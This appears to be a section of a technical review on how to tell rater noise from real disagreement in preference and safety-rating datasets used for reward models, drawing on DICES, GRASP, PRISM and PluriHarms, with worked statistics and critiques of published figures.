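Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, use nearly the same equation but interpret it very differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, eight clinicians scored the five possible answers to each of 57 questions about psychiatric triage and record-keeping. The researchers converted the scores into pairs, counting any higher score as a preference and dropping ties. They then gave each clinician a constant and a slope, which multiplies the gap as $b$ does. They assume that most differences between clinicians are legitimate, because some experts apply stricter criteria than others.

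Pairs that come from one set of scores can never contradict one another. A low slope therefore means that a clinician ranked the answers differently from the shared ranking, but it doesn't show whether that was a slip or a settled clinical opinion. Comparing a clinician's repeat scores for the same question may help distinguish the two. The data must include some repeats, because each question received 11.5 sets of scores on average from only eight clinicians.

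### Rationality by age and gender

For comparing subgroups, the most relevant version makes $b$ depend on recorded characteristics. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, adapt it from the scale heterogeneity model in marketing research:

$$b(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^\top \psi(x)$$

Here $x$ holds the rater's characteristics, $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ turn them into numbers, and $\gamma$ holds the effects to estimate. The first term has a fixed coefficient of 1. Without this term, the analyst could double every effect in $\gamma$, halve every reward and get the same probabilities. All raters share one reward function, a weighted sum of 2,048 features that a small language model extracts from the prompt and response.

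They fitted this model to the PRISM feedback dataset after converting the scores from its 1,500 participants into 42,306 pairs. The table shows some of the estimated effects on $b$, each relative to a baseline group.

| Characteristic | Effect on b | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Age 45–54 | 0.252 | 0.247 to 0.257 |
| Age 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
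| Lives in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Unsure about having used one directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Liu and colleagues interpret a higher coefficient as greater rationality and conclude that fluency in English makes preference judgements more reliable. Under this interpretation, people aged 55 to 64 are also noticeably more reliable than the baseline age group.

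The intervals are much too narrow for a claim about groups of people. They are calculated as if the 42,306 pairs were independent, but each person contributed about 28 pairs on average, and many come from the same set of scores. If individual values of $b$ vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, a comparison between two groups of 750 people has an interval of about ±0.03. The reported interval for gender is almost nine times narrower. With realistic intervals, the effect of fluency would be indistinguishable from zero, while the age effects would probably remain.

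Interpreting $b$ as consistency requires everyone to have the same rewards, and wider intervals would not remove that requirement. Suppose every reward gap has a size of 1, everyone has a $b$ of 1, and the reward model has learned the majority's preferences. A minority agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs and has the opposite preference on the other 20%. Members of the minority then choose the response with the higher estimated reward 64% of the time, so their estimated $b$ is 0.57, even though they are exactly as consistent as the majority. This is another form of the problem caused by the missing group-by-item term.

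People who consistently prefer what most others reject would get a negative $b$, which Liu and colleagues describe as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. The PRISM results may mean that older participants answered more carefully, or that their preferences were closer to the pooled reward function.

### Several explanations for the same 62%

Suppose one group, with a $b$ of 1 and a reward gap of 1, chooses response A over response B 73% of the time, while another group chooses A 62% of the time. The second group could have twice as much noise, or it could care half as much about the difference between the responses. It could also consist of perfectly consistent people, of whom 62% prefer A and 38% prefer B.

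Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add the possibility of hidden ties. If 24% of the group prefers A and the other 76% sees no difference but has to choose, half of that 76% will pick A, and the total is again 62%.

The table lists what further data would show in each case. Agreement between two raters is the same in every case, so no agreement statistic from a single round can distinguish the cases.

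| Explanation | Two raters agree | A rater repeats the same choice | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More noise (b = 0.5, gap = 1) | 53% | 53% | 0% |
| Weaker preference (b = 1, gap = 0.5) | 53% | 53% | 0% |
| Settled split, 62 to 38 | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| 24% prefer A, 76% undecided | 53% | 62% | 76% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that when each label is an anonymous forced choice, many mixtures of noise, settled disagreement and hidden ties produce exactly the same labels. Because this limit comes from the data, any test that uses only these labels to choose between two such mixtures will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many labels are collected.

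Repeated choices identify the settled part. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as the variance between raters in their average answer, with A coded as +1 and B as −1. They show that

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different answers to the same pair. In the settled split, two raters disagree 47% of the time and nobody changes an answer, so $\tau$ is 0.94. In the first two rows of the table it is zero. Identifying the hidden ties requires letting some raters decline to choose.

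In their simulations, a rule that used only single choices performed close to chance at deciding whether disagreement called for averaging out noise, personalising the model or asking more questions. When raters repeated choices and could abstain, the rule reliably told the three situations apart. The simulated raters followed the theory exactly, but real raters may not. For example, some might always pick the first response when undecided.

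Estimates of $\tau$ for a small group need correcting before they are compared with those for a larger group. The simplest estimate for a pair is too low by up to 1/$n$, where $n$ is the number of individual choices. If a minority makes 20 choices and a majority makes 200 on an evenly split pair, the estimate is too low by 0.05 for the minority and 0.005 for the majority. Without a correction, the minority's disagreement would look less settled, and therefore noisier, than it is. Saravanan and colleagues give an estimate without this bias.

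### Noise or weaker preferences

Asking a person to make the same choice again does not show whether they make large errors or care little about the difference between the two responses (the first two rows of the table), because people in both cases change their answers often.

The market researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described this problem for consumer choices in 1993, and the sociologist Paul Allison described it in 1999 for comparisons of logistic regression coefficients between groups such as men and women. Each coefficient is the true effect divided by the size of the errors, so larger errors shrink all of a group's coefficients.

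Suppose accuracy and politeness have coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8 among younger raters. If both are half as large among older raters, at 0.6 and 0.4, more noise is a natural explanation, because it shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. If the older raters' coefficients are 1.2 and 0.4, noise alone can't explain the difference. Older raters might have the same noise and care half as much about politeness, or they might have twice the noise and care twice as much about accuracy. To decide between these explanations, the analyst has to assume that at least one effect is the same in both groups, as Allison's method does. The model that Liu and colleagues fitted to PRISM makes this assumption for all 2,048 effects.

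An analyst can check part of this assumption. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes a personalised reward model in which a rater's characteristics change the weight on each feature of a response. A model with a covariate-dependent $b$ is the special case where those characteristics scale all the weights by the same factor. If the personalised model predicts new choices better than this special case, the groups prefer different things, and a difference in $b$ does not adequately summarise how they differ. If it doesn't, the groups' preferences may be proportional, or the data may be too sparse to show otherwise.

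A single $b$ for a whole group can mislead even when everyone shares the same rewards. Suppose half of a group's raters have a $b$ of 2 and the other half 0.2. On pairs with a gap of 1, the group chooses the better response 72% of the time, which corresponds to a $b$ of 0.92. On pairs with a gap of 3, it does so 82% of the time, which corresponds to a $b$ of only 0.51, because the raters with a $b$ of 0.2 still make many mistakes on easy pairs. The group's apparent rationality therefore depends on how difficult the pairs are. The model needs a separate $b$ for each rater, varying around a group average.

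### Choices among three or more responses

A related problem arises when raters are a mix of hidden types. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a result that choices between two responses cannot identify how preferences are distributed in such a population, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Saravanan and colleagues credit a similar finding to Chidambaram and colleagues.

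The split on each pair of responses can be the same in a divided population as in one where everyone chooses at random. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while everyone in another population chooses at random. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations. If people rank all three responses at once, only two of the six possible orders appear in the first population, while all six appear in the second.

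One ranking per person still doesn't prove that the second population is noisy, because its members could hold all six rankings in equal numbers and never change their minds. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) combines rankings with ratings to estimate how many hidden groups a population contains, what each group prefers and how strong its internal consensus is. One of its datasets is a survey of Japanese adults about types of sushi. Each hidden group has its own preferences, so a group that disagrees with the majority doesn't look inconsistent. But here too, weak consensus within a group could come from noise or from a further mixture of tastes.

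If the dataset records who made each choice, a rater's choices between each pair of three responses can reveal inconsistency even if no pair is repeated. For example, the rater may prefer A to B and B to C but C to A. A rater choosing at random produces such a cycle 25% of the time, and one who follows a fixed ranking never does. If the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, a rater with a $b$ of 1 produces a cycle 13% of the time and a rater with a $b$ of 0.5 does so 21% of the time.

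Circles can appear even when a rater makes no mistake. Raheja and Pochhi note that they arise when different qualities dominate different comparisons. A rater might judge one pair on accuracy and the next on tone, and do the same a month later. Pairs derived from scores contain no circles, so this check cannot be used on PRISM's pairs or the clinicians' data.

### When a difference in rationality is a difference in noise

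An analyst can interpret a lower $b$ in one group as more noise under these conditions:

- Both groups judge the same pairs in random order, and the model allows for each rater's position habit.
- The model lets each group have its own preferences on particular pairs.
- Raters judge some pairs twice, with the order swapped, so that settled personal tastes do not lower $b$.
- At least some raters can declare a tie.
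- The model lets $b$ vary between raters in the same group, and the intervals reflect the number of raters.
- The typical size of the reward gap is the same in both groups.

An analyst cannot confirm the last condition from choices alone, because a group that cares half as much about everything makes the same choices as one with twice the noise. Confirming it takes outside knowledge. Freedman and colleagues had such knowledge in a case study where the "raters" were COVID-19 tests. They knew the true difference between an infected and a healthy patient, so they could get each test's $b$ directly from its accuracy.

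For preference labels, the nearest equivalent is a set of pairs in which one response is a copy of the other with a planted factual error. With these pairs, it is more plausible that both groups see a gap of about the same size. But a rater's $b$ may differ between topics, so a group that misses more factual errors is not necessarily less consistent when judging humour or tone.

Estimating a rater's noise equally well also takes far more choices than numerical scores. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a comparison is most informative when the two responses differ clearly but the outcome is still uncertain. Even at the best gap between responses, and with all the rewards known, an analyst needs nearly five times as many choices as scores. The factor is about ten at a gap of 1 and 34 at a gap of 0.5.

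The design recommended in the previous section had an 89% chance of detecting a variance ratio of 1.5. If its raters chose between responses at a typical gap of 1 instead of giving scores, the chance would be at most about 63%. A project that mainly aims to compare noise should therefore collect scores on at least some of its items and check whether the groups use the scale differently.

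## Agreement within and between demographic groups in safety ratings

The most detailed published comparisons of agreement between demographic groups use safety ratings, in which people judge whether a single AI response is harmful rather than choosing between two responses. A strict rater who calls most responses unsafe will often disagree with a lenient one, even if both would always pick the same response from a pair. Agreement figures for safety ratings therefore cannot be applied directly to the pairwise choices used to train most reward models.

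### The DICES datasets

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two sets of conversations, 1,340 in total, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In DICES-990, each of the 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the US and India. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the US each rated all 350 conversations. The raters reported their gender, age group and race or ethnicity.

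Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation, so a given conversation may not have two Black raters to compare. After quality checks, DICES-350 has 104 raters, 23 of them Black, who all rated the same conversations. Each conversation therefore provides 253 pairs of Black raters and 1,863 pairs of one Black rater and one rater from another group, and no group received harder conversations than another.

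Raters in DICES-350 answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall label "unsafe". This rule complicates a comparison of noise because it can make careless raters look strict. If a rater has a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, and the errors are independent, the rater will mark about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe. If the chance is 2%, the rater will mark about 28% as unsafe.

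Quality checks removed 19 raters from DICES-350, for example for answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Judging by the counts before and after, the checks removed 14 of 61 men, 5 of 62 women and none of the 22 Latine raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes the same kind of screening and adds that raters could be reviewed for disagreeing with others unusually often. Removing such raters may well improve the dataset, but it also discards much of the evidence about which groups contain careless raters.

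### From agreement to an index

*GRASP* measures in-group agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often two members of the group give the same item different labels, and $D_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Cross-group agreement is the same calculation for pairs of one member and one outsider. The group association index is in-group agreement divided by cross-group agreement. An index of 1 means members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders.

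Suppose two large groups each judge ten conversations. On every conversation, 90% of each group's members give the same answer, and "safe" and "unsafe" are equally common overall. Two members of the same group agree 82% of the time, and chance agreement is 50%, so in-group agreement is (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64. If the groups' majority answers match on eight conversations and differ on two, two people from different groups agree 69.2% of the time. With the same correction for chance, cross-group agreement is 0.384, and the index is 0.64/0.384 = 1.67 for both groups.

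The index can also exceed 1 when the groups hold the same views. In the last column of the table, both groups lean the same way on all ten conversations, but only 70% of the second group gives the usual answer.

| | Different views | Same views, more scatter in second group |
|---|---|---|
| In-group agreement, first group | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| In-group agreement, second group | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Cross-group agreement | 0.38 | 0.32 |
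| Index, first group | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Index, second group | 1.67 | 0.50 |

The first group has an index of 2 only because the outsiders are so scattered. High in-group agreement combined with low cross-group agreement therefore points to views that set a group apart only if the outsiders also agree well among themselves. An analyst can check this by estimating the correlation between the two groups' typical judgements:

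$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{cross}}}{\sqrt{A_{\text{in},1} \times A_{\text{in},2}}}$$

The correlation is 0.60 in the first case and 1 in the second. Psychologists call this a correction for attenuation. The correction is only approximate when one group says "unsafe" much more often than the other.

The second group's low agreement on both counts could come from noise or from real disagreement among its members. Each member might make mistakes on 30% of conversations, compared with 10% in the first group, or 30% of members might hold a stable minority view on any given conversation. One round of ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

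### Testing many groups

*GRASP* tests each figure with the permutation test described in the section on sample sizes, which shuffles raters between groups while keeping each rater's ratings together. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme result than the real groups.

The calculation counts only shuffles that are extreme in the same direction as the observed result. When there is no real difference, an analyst who treats *p*-values below 5% as significant will therefore find about 10% of results significant, 5% in each direction.

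The Benjamini-Hochberg correction then adjusts for the number of tests. The analyst sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, the threshold is 0.0025 for the first, 0.005 for the second, and so on. The analyst finds the largest *p*-value that is at or below its threshold, then accepts that result and all those with smaller *p*-values. Under standard conditions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results at or below 5%.

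### Race, gender and age in DICES-350

The table gives some of the results for DICES-350.

| Group | Raters | In-group | Cross-group | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
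| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Of the 60 figures for age, gender, race, and race combined with gender, at least 17 were significant before correction, compared with about six expected by chance. Some differences are therefore probably real, but only the index for White men, which is based on nine people, remained significant after correction.

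Latine raters apparently judged the conversations much as other raters did but varied less among themselves, so their index of 1.14 does not seem to reflect distinctive views. The published figures imply that the other raters' in-group agreement was about 0.16, which puts the correlation between the two groups' judgements close to 1. For White men, the same calculation gives about 0.9.

Asian women had the lowest agreement both with each other and with outsiders. *GRASP* interprets an index this far below 1 as a sign that the group contains subgroups whose members agree more with outsiders, but inconsistent answers would produce the same pattern.

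Age made little difference. In-group agreement was 0.166 for both Generation Z and the oldest group (Generation X and older), and 0.189 for millennials. None of the age results was significant.

The ranking of groups also depends on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed most by Krippendorff's alpha, but White raters agreed most by the average share of a group that chose its most popular answer. That share isn't corrected for chance, so it is higher for a group that gives one answer most of the time. White men, for example, chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

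### Age bands in a second dataset

The age differences reported in *GRASP* come from another dataset, D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. In-group agreement was 0.115 for people aged 18 to 30, 0.089 for those aged 30 to 50 and 0.110 for those over 50. The first two figures remained significant after correction.

The middle band had a cross-group agreement of 0.104 and an index of 0.85. The correlation between its judgements and everyone else's works out to about 1, so its members seem to have shared the general view of which comments were offensive but varied more around it in their individual ratings. This is one of the published comparisons that come closest to showing that one age band's ratings are noisier.

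However, agreement among raters aged 30 to 50 was not low in every region. It was 0.033 in what the dataset calls the Sinosphere and 0.060 in the Indian cultural sphere, but 0.112 in Oceania. Something about the raters recruited in particular regions may explain the low agreement better than age does. The analysis also includes no repeat ratings, so the raters could have held settled opinions that differed from one another.

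The highest index in D3 was 2.23, for Sinosphere raters over 50. Their in-group agreement was 0.137 and their cross-group agreement was 0.061, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 with other raters' judgements. This looks like a real difference in views, but the estimate is uncertain because the group's 104 members gave only about 35 ratings each. That is fewer ratings in total than there were comments, so many comments did not have two ratings from the group to compare.

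### Judgements of AI-generated images

In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) asked about 630 people to rate the harmfulness of AI images generated from written prompts. They recruited equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and each person rated 50 of the 1,000 images. The researchers favoured images that experts had disagreed about, which probably lowered agreement overall.

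Black raters had an in-group agreement of 0.257, close to the average for all groups, and a cross-group agreement of 0.230, the lowest of any ethnic group. Their index of 1.12 was the only one for a single characteristic that remained significant after correction. Their in-group agreement does not suggest that they were noisier than other raters. The implied correlation between their judgements and those of other raters is about 0.9, so their views overlapped heavily with other raters' but differed on some images.

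In-group agreement among Black raters was lower in older age groups, at 0.326 for Generation Z, 0.307 for millennials and 0.241 for Generation X. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a later paper in this line of work, also reports an index of 1.38 for Black raters in Generation Z, compared with 1.03 for Generation Z as a whole. However, with about 32 raters per image, a typical image had only about two Black raters from Generation Z.

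Agreement on a scale from 0 to 4 also depends on how people use the scale. Rastogi and colleagues found that some groups chose the end points more often and others the middle. Two people who rank the images identically can therefore give them different scores. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) addresses this problem by studying how different groups' scores change with the severity of a violation.

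### Offence on one's own behalf and on others'

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) used 2,338 YouTube comments on US cable news videos. Raters said whether they found each comment offensive, then predicted whether people of other political leanings would, a judgement called vicarious offence.

When raters gave their own opinions, in-group agreement was 0.208 among Independents, 0.176 among Democrats and 0.139 among Republicans. Republicans agreed slightly more when predicting the views of Democrats (0.164) and about as much when predicting those of Independents (0.141). This hints that their lower agreement reflects varied opinions rather than general carelessness, which should have lowered agreement on both tasks. However, none of the Republican results for personal offence was significant, and predicting a stereotype may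 be easier than reporting an opinion.

Independents predicted Republicans' judgements better than Democrats did. Cross-group agreement with Republicans' own answers was 0.163 for Independents' predictions and 0.127 for Democrats' predictions. A project could use such predictions to supplement a small group's ratings, but they measure what outsiders believe about the group, not how consistently its members answer.

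Pandita and colleagues also analysed 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Republicans again had the lowest in-group agreement, at 0.185, compared with 0.283 for Democrats and 0.292 for Independents. The researchers then removed 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 Independents who scored poorly on CrowdTruth, a method that rates people by how well they agree with others. Republican agreement rose to 0.307, the highest of the three groups.

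The group's apparent noisiness came largely from those 12 people, who may have been careless or may have held consistent views that few others shared. CrowdTruth gives low scores in both cases, so agreement was bound to rise after it removed them. On the YouTube data, Pandita and colleagues found that filtering changed which results were significant about as often as expected by chance, and they advise against treating their *p*-values as formal tests.

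### Models of who rates higher

Multilevel models estimate how a rater's characteristics affect the rating, rather than comparing agreement scores. They include separate terms for each rater and each item. Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian models of this kind to more than 100,000 ratings of all 1,340 DICES conversations.

In one DICES-350 conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the Black raters, 70% called the exchange unsafe, compared with only 36% of the White raters. Treating this gap as noise would discard a view that most of the Black raters held.

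Across all the conversations, race and gender had little clear effect separately but mattered in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. The age effect is harder to interpret, because the paper reports in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones.

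In the models, Indigenous raters also appeared to respond more strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for White raters. However, the estimate for Indigenous raters is based on only ten people. The models also fix the size of the random error for everyone, so a group could appear to respond more strongly just because its ratings were less noisy. A low rationality parameter is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean either noise or weak preferences.

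Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, extended this approach to eight datasets, including DICES-990 and D3. They prefer multilevel models because agreement measures need many ratings from every subgroup. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the models reduced the variance in raters' average strictness by a mean of 5.25% (7.41% in DICES-990), so about 95% of that variance remained within demographic groups. *PluriHarms* (2026) likewise found that raters' traits explained only about 7% of the variance in harm ratings.

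Adding each rater's cultural zone, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe, significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets after accounting for demographics. But all these models assume the same residual variance for every group. They can show that one group gives higher ratings than another and, with extra terms, that it judges particular items differently, but they cannot show that its members are less consistent.

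Saakyan and colleagues looked separately for differences on particular items. They divided countries into four groups by their values and counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority would probably call it unsafe in only one group. About 10% of items qualified in most datasets, and about 3% did with a stricter probability threshold. Some items would qualify by chance, because two evenly divided groups can easily fall on opposite sides of 50%.

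### When groups read the question differently

Raters can also disagree because one takes "harmful" to mean dangerous and another takes it to mean upsetting. If people who judge a response the same way give systematically different answers depending on their group, the question lacks measurement invariance. Cross-group agreement falls when the two readings divide along group lines. If both readings are common within one group, agreement within that group also falls, and its ratings look noisy even though each member applies a consistent definition.

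In the image study, the size of the gap between Black and White raters depended on the wording of the question. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful an image was to the rater, the average was 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters, a gap of 0.43. When they asked how harmful it would be to other people, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, a gap of 0.20. The two questions measure different things, so neither gap is wrong. But if a study asked only whether an image was "harmful", each rater would have to decide whether that meant harmful to themselves or to other people.

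Tests of differential item functioning look for such problems. They come from educational testing, where an exam question is suspect if equally able students from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For safety ratings, the analyst can use the answers to several questions to estimate how severe each conversation is, then fit

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\,\theta G$$

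Here $\theta$ is the severity and $G$ is 1 for raters in one group and 0 for the rest. If $\beta_3$ is zero but $\beta_2$ is not, the group is either more likely or less likely than the other raters to say "yes" at every level of severity. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, the gap changes with severity. A negative $\beta_3$ may mean that the group interprets the question differently, or that its answers are noisier, since noise also flattens the relation between severity and response.

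The test needs some questions that both groups understand in the same way. If one group interprets every question more broadly than the other, the whole difference looks like general strictness. DICES has enough questions for this test, but a dataset with only one overall choice per pair of responses does not.

Research on hate speech has gone furthest in this direction. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) presents a model that estimates how hateful each comment is, how readily raters answer "yes" to each question and how severe each rater is. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) used this approach and found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. A single severity score per rater would not capture this, because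 the rater's severity depends on the target of the comment.

A more recent analysis of part of the same data, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), found that the language associated with higher hate-speech ratings differed between White raters and raters of colour. The two groups' average ratings differed very little. However, the test treated all 44,813 ratings as independent, so its *p*-value overstates the evidence that the two groups of people differ.

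Testing for strict invariance comes close to a direct test of noise. Analysts first check whether several questions measure the same thing in each group, then whether the questions have the same slopes and baselines. Strict invariance, the last stage, also requires equal residual variances. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) compared older and younger raters of hate speech and found that strict invariance did not hold. If the earlier stages hold, such a failure means that one group's answers scatter more around the underlying judgement. This scatter includes any stable personal reading of a question, so only repeated ratings could show whether the noisier group was also less consistent.

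## Repeated ratings and whether demographics predict inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people change their own answers by searching two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once. They also tested whether demographic characteristics predict inconsistency and found that none clearly did. But their measure responds so weakly to noise that the test could easily have missed a group whose answers were twice as noisy.

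### PRISM and PluriHarms

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to chat with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software saved the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each further message. Participants completed 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 responses, an average of about 46 per person recruited.

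Hiding the number kept participants from re-entering a remembered score. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider adds some noise within each person's ratings, since it takes more thought than picking a winner. PRISM is also a poor basis for comparing groups because people chose their own topics, so different groups judged different items.

*PluriHarms* is much better suited to group comparisons. In it, 100 people in the US each saw the same 150 prompts in random order and scored, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI system to give a helpful and accurate answer. A language model had written the prompts at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers chose more from the middle levels. They excluded eight other participants who failed attention checks. As a further check, everyone scored three plainly harmful requests, which averaged 92, and three plainly harmless ones,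 which averaged 6.6. But each rater scored each of the 150 prompts only once.

### Looking for repeats

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to convert every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

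| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity (1 = identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Mean difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

Even fairly reliable raters will often rate the same item at least 15 points differently on two occasions. In the earlier example of two groups with the same ICC, the occasion noise variance was 100 in the opinionated group and 200 in the changeable group. If the noise is normally distributed, a rater's two ratings of the same item would differ by at least 15 points 29% of the time in the opinionated group and 45% of the time in the changeable group.

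The PRISM figures conflict with each other. It is odd that the median rater is inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs when only 19.9% of all pairs are inconsistent. The mean difference of 23.7 points is also too high. About 80% of the 683 pairs differ by less than 15 points. Even if those pairs differed by 14 points on average, the other 136 would have to average 63 points to produce that mean.

An appendix to the study gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, but this rate is based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The median and the mean difference in the table probably come from this larger set.

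Most of the larger set probably consists of different answers to the same prompt. Four answers to one opening prompt make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could produce up to 48,066 pairs with identical prompts. A participant who gives one model's answer 90 and another's 40 is not inconsistent, because the task is to tell good answers from bad ones. The rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the minimum similarity is 0.60 or 1.00. If unstable opinions caused the differences, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike.

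The 683 pairs behind the 19.9% figure apparently also had to contain similar responses. Even so, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. The 56.4% figure is therefore not good evidence that the typical PRISM rater is inconsistent, and the 19.9% figure may still include some reasonable differences.

The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and for four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to get a higher harm score. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. If these cases are no longer counted as inconsistent, the rate falls from 36% to 20%.

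### Forty-four identical exchanges

Of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 had the same prompt, response and model. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

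Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

- They called 25 cases non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real opinion but had to give a score.
- In 14 cases, they thought the rater had constructed a preference on the spot. The Kanye West answer might seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another.
- They attributed four cases to misreading or confusion, such as a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the prompt.
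- They judged one case to be a genuine but unsettled opinion.

All 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were classified as non-attitudes, compared with none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. The method partly produced this pattern, because one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content.

The 44 cases show that some people give very different scores to identical text, but not how often this happens. Every case comes from a set already limited to score differences of at least 15 points, so there is no count of identical exchanges that received similar scores.

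Some of these ratings may also have been made at the same time. In turns after the opening prompt, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model, and short replies can be identical. One participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical copies of a "You're welcome!" message that mentioned investing money. If both copies were on the screen together, the difference might reflect carelessness or a feeling that one answer had to win, but not a change of mind over time.

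### The same request in different words

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording affected the scores. They judged three of the seven pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. On these pairs, the two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of observations, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

| Request | Average scores | Differ by more than 30 points |
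|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app prompts provide the clearest evidence of individual inconsistency. Their average ratings are almost equal, but more than a fifth of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 93 to the version about a security researcher and 12 to the version about studying penetration testing.

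The reactor prompts are harder to interpret. One rater scored them 100 and 0, but the averages also differed by 15 points, so many raters apparently found the first version worse. The first version mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which may sound more like ordinary engineering. If a rater always reacts this way, the gap between the two scores reflects sensitivity to wording rather than occasion noise, because the rater would give the same scores again next week.

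The 5% rate for the Goldman Sachs prompts is weak evidence about consistency, because most scores are close to zero and have little room to vary.

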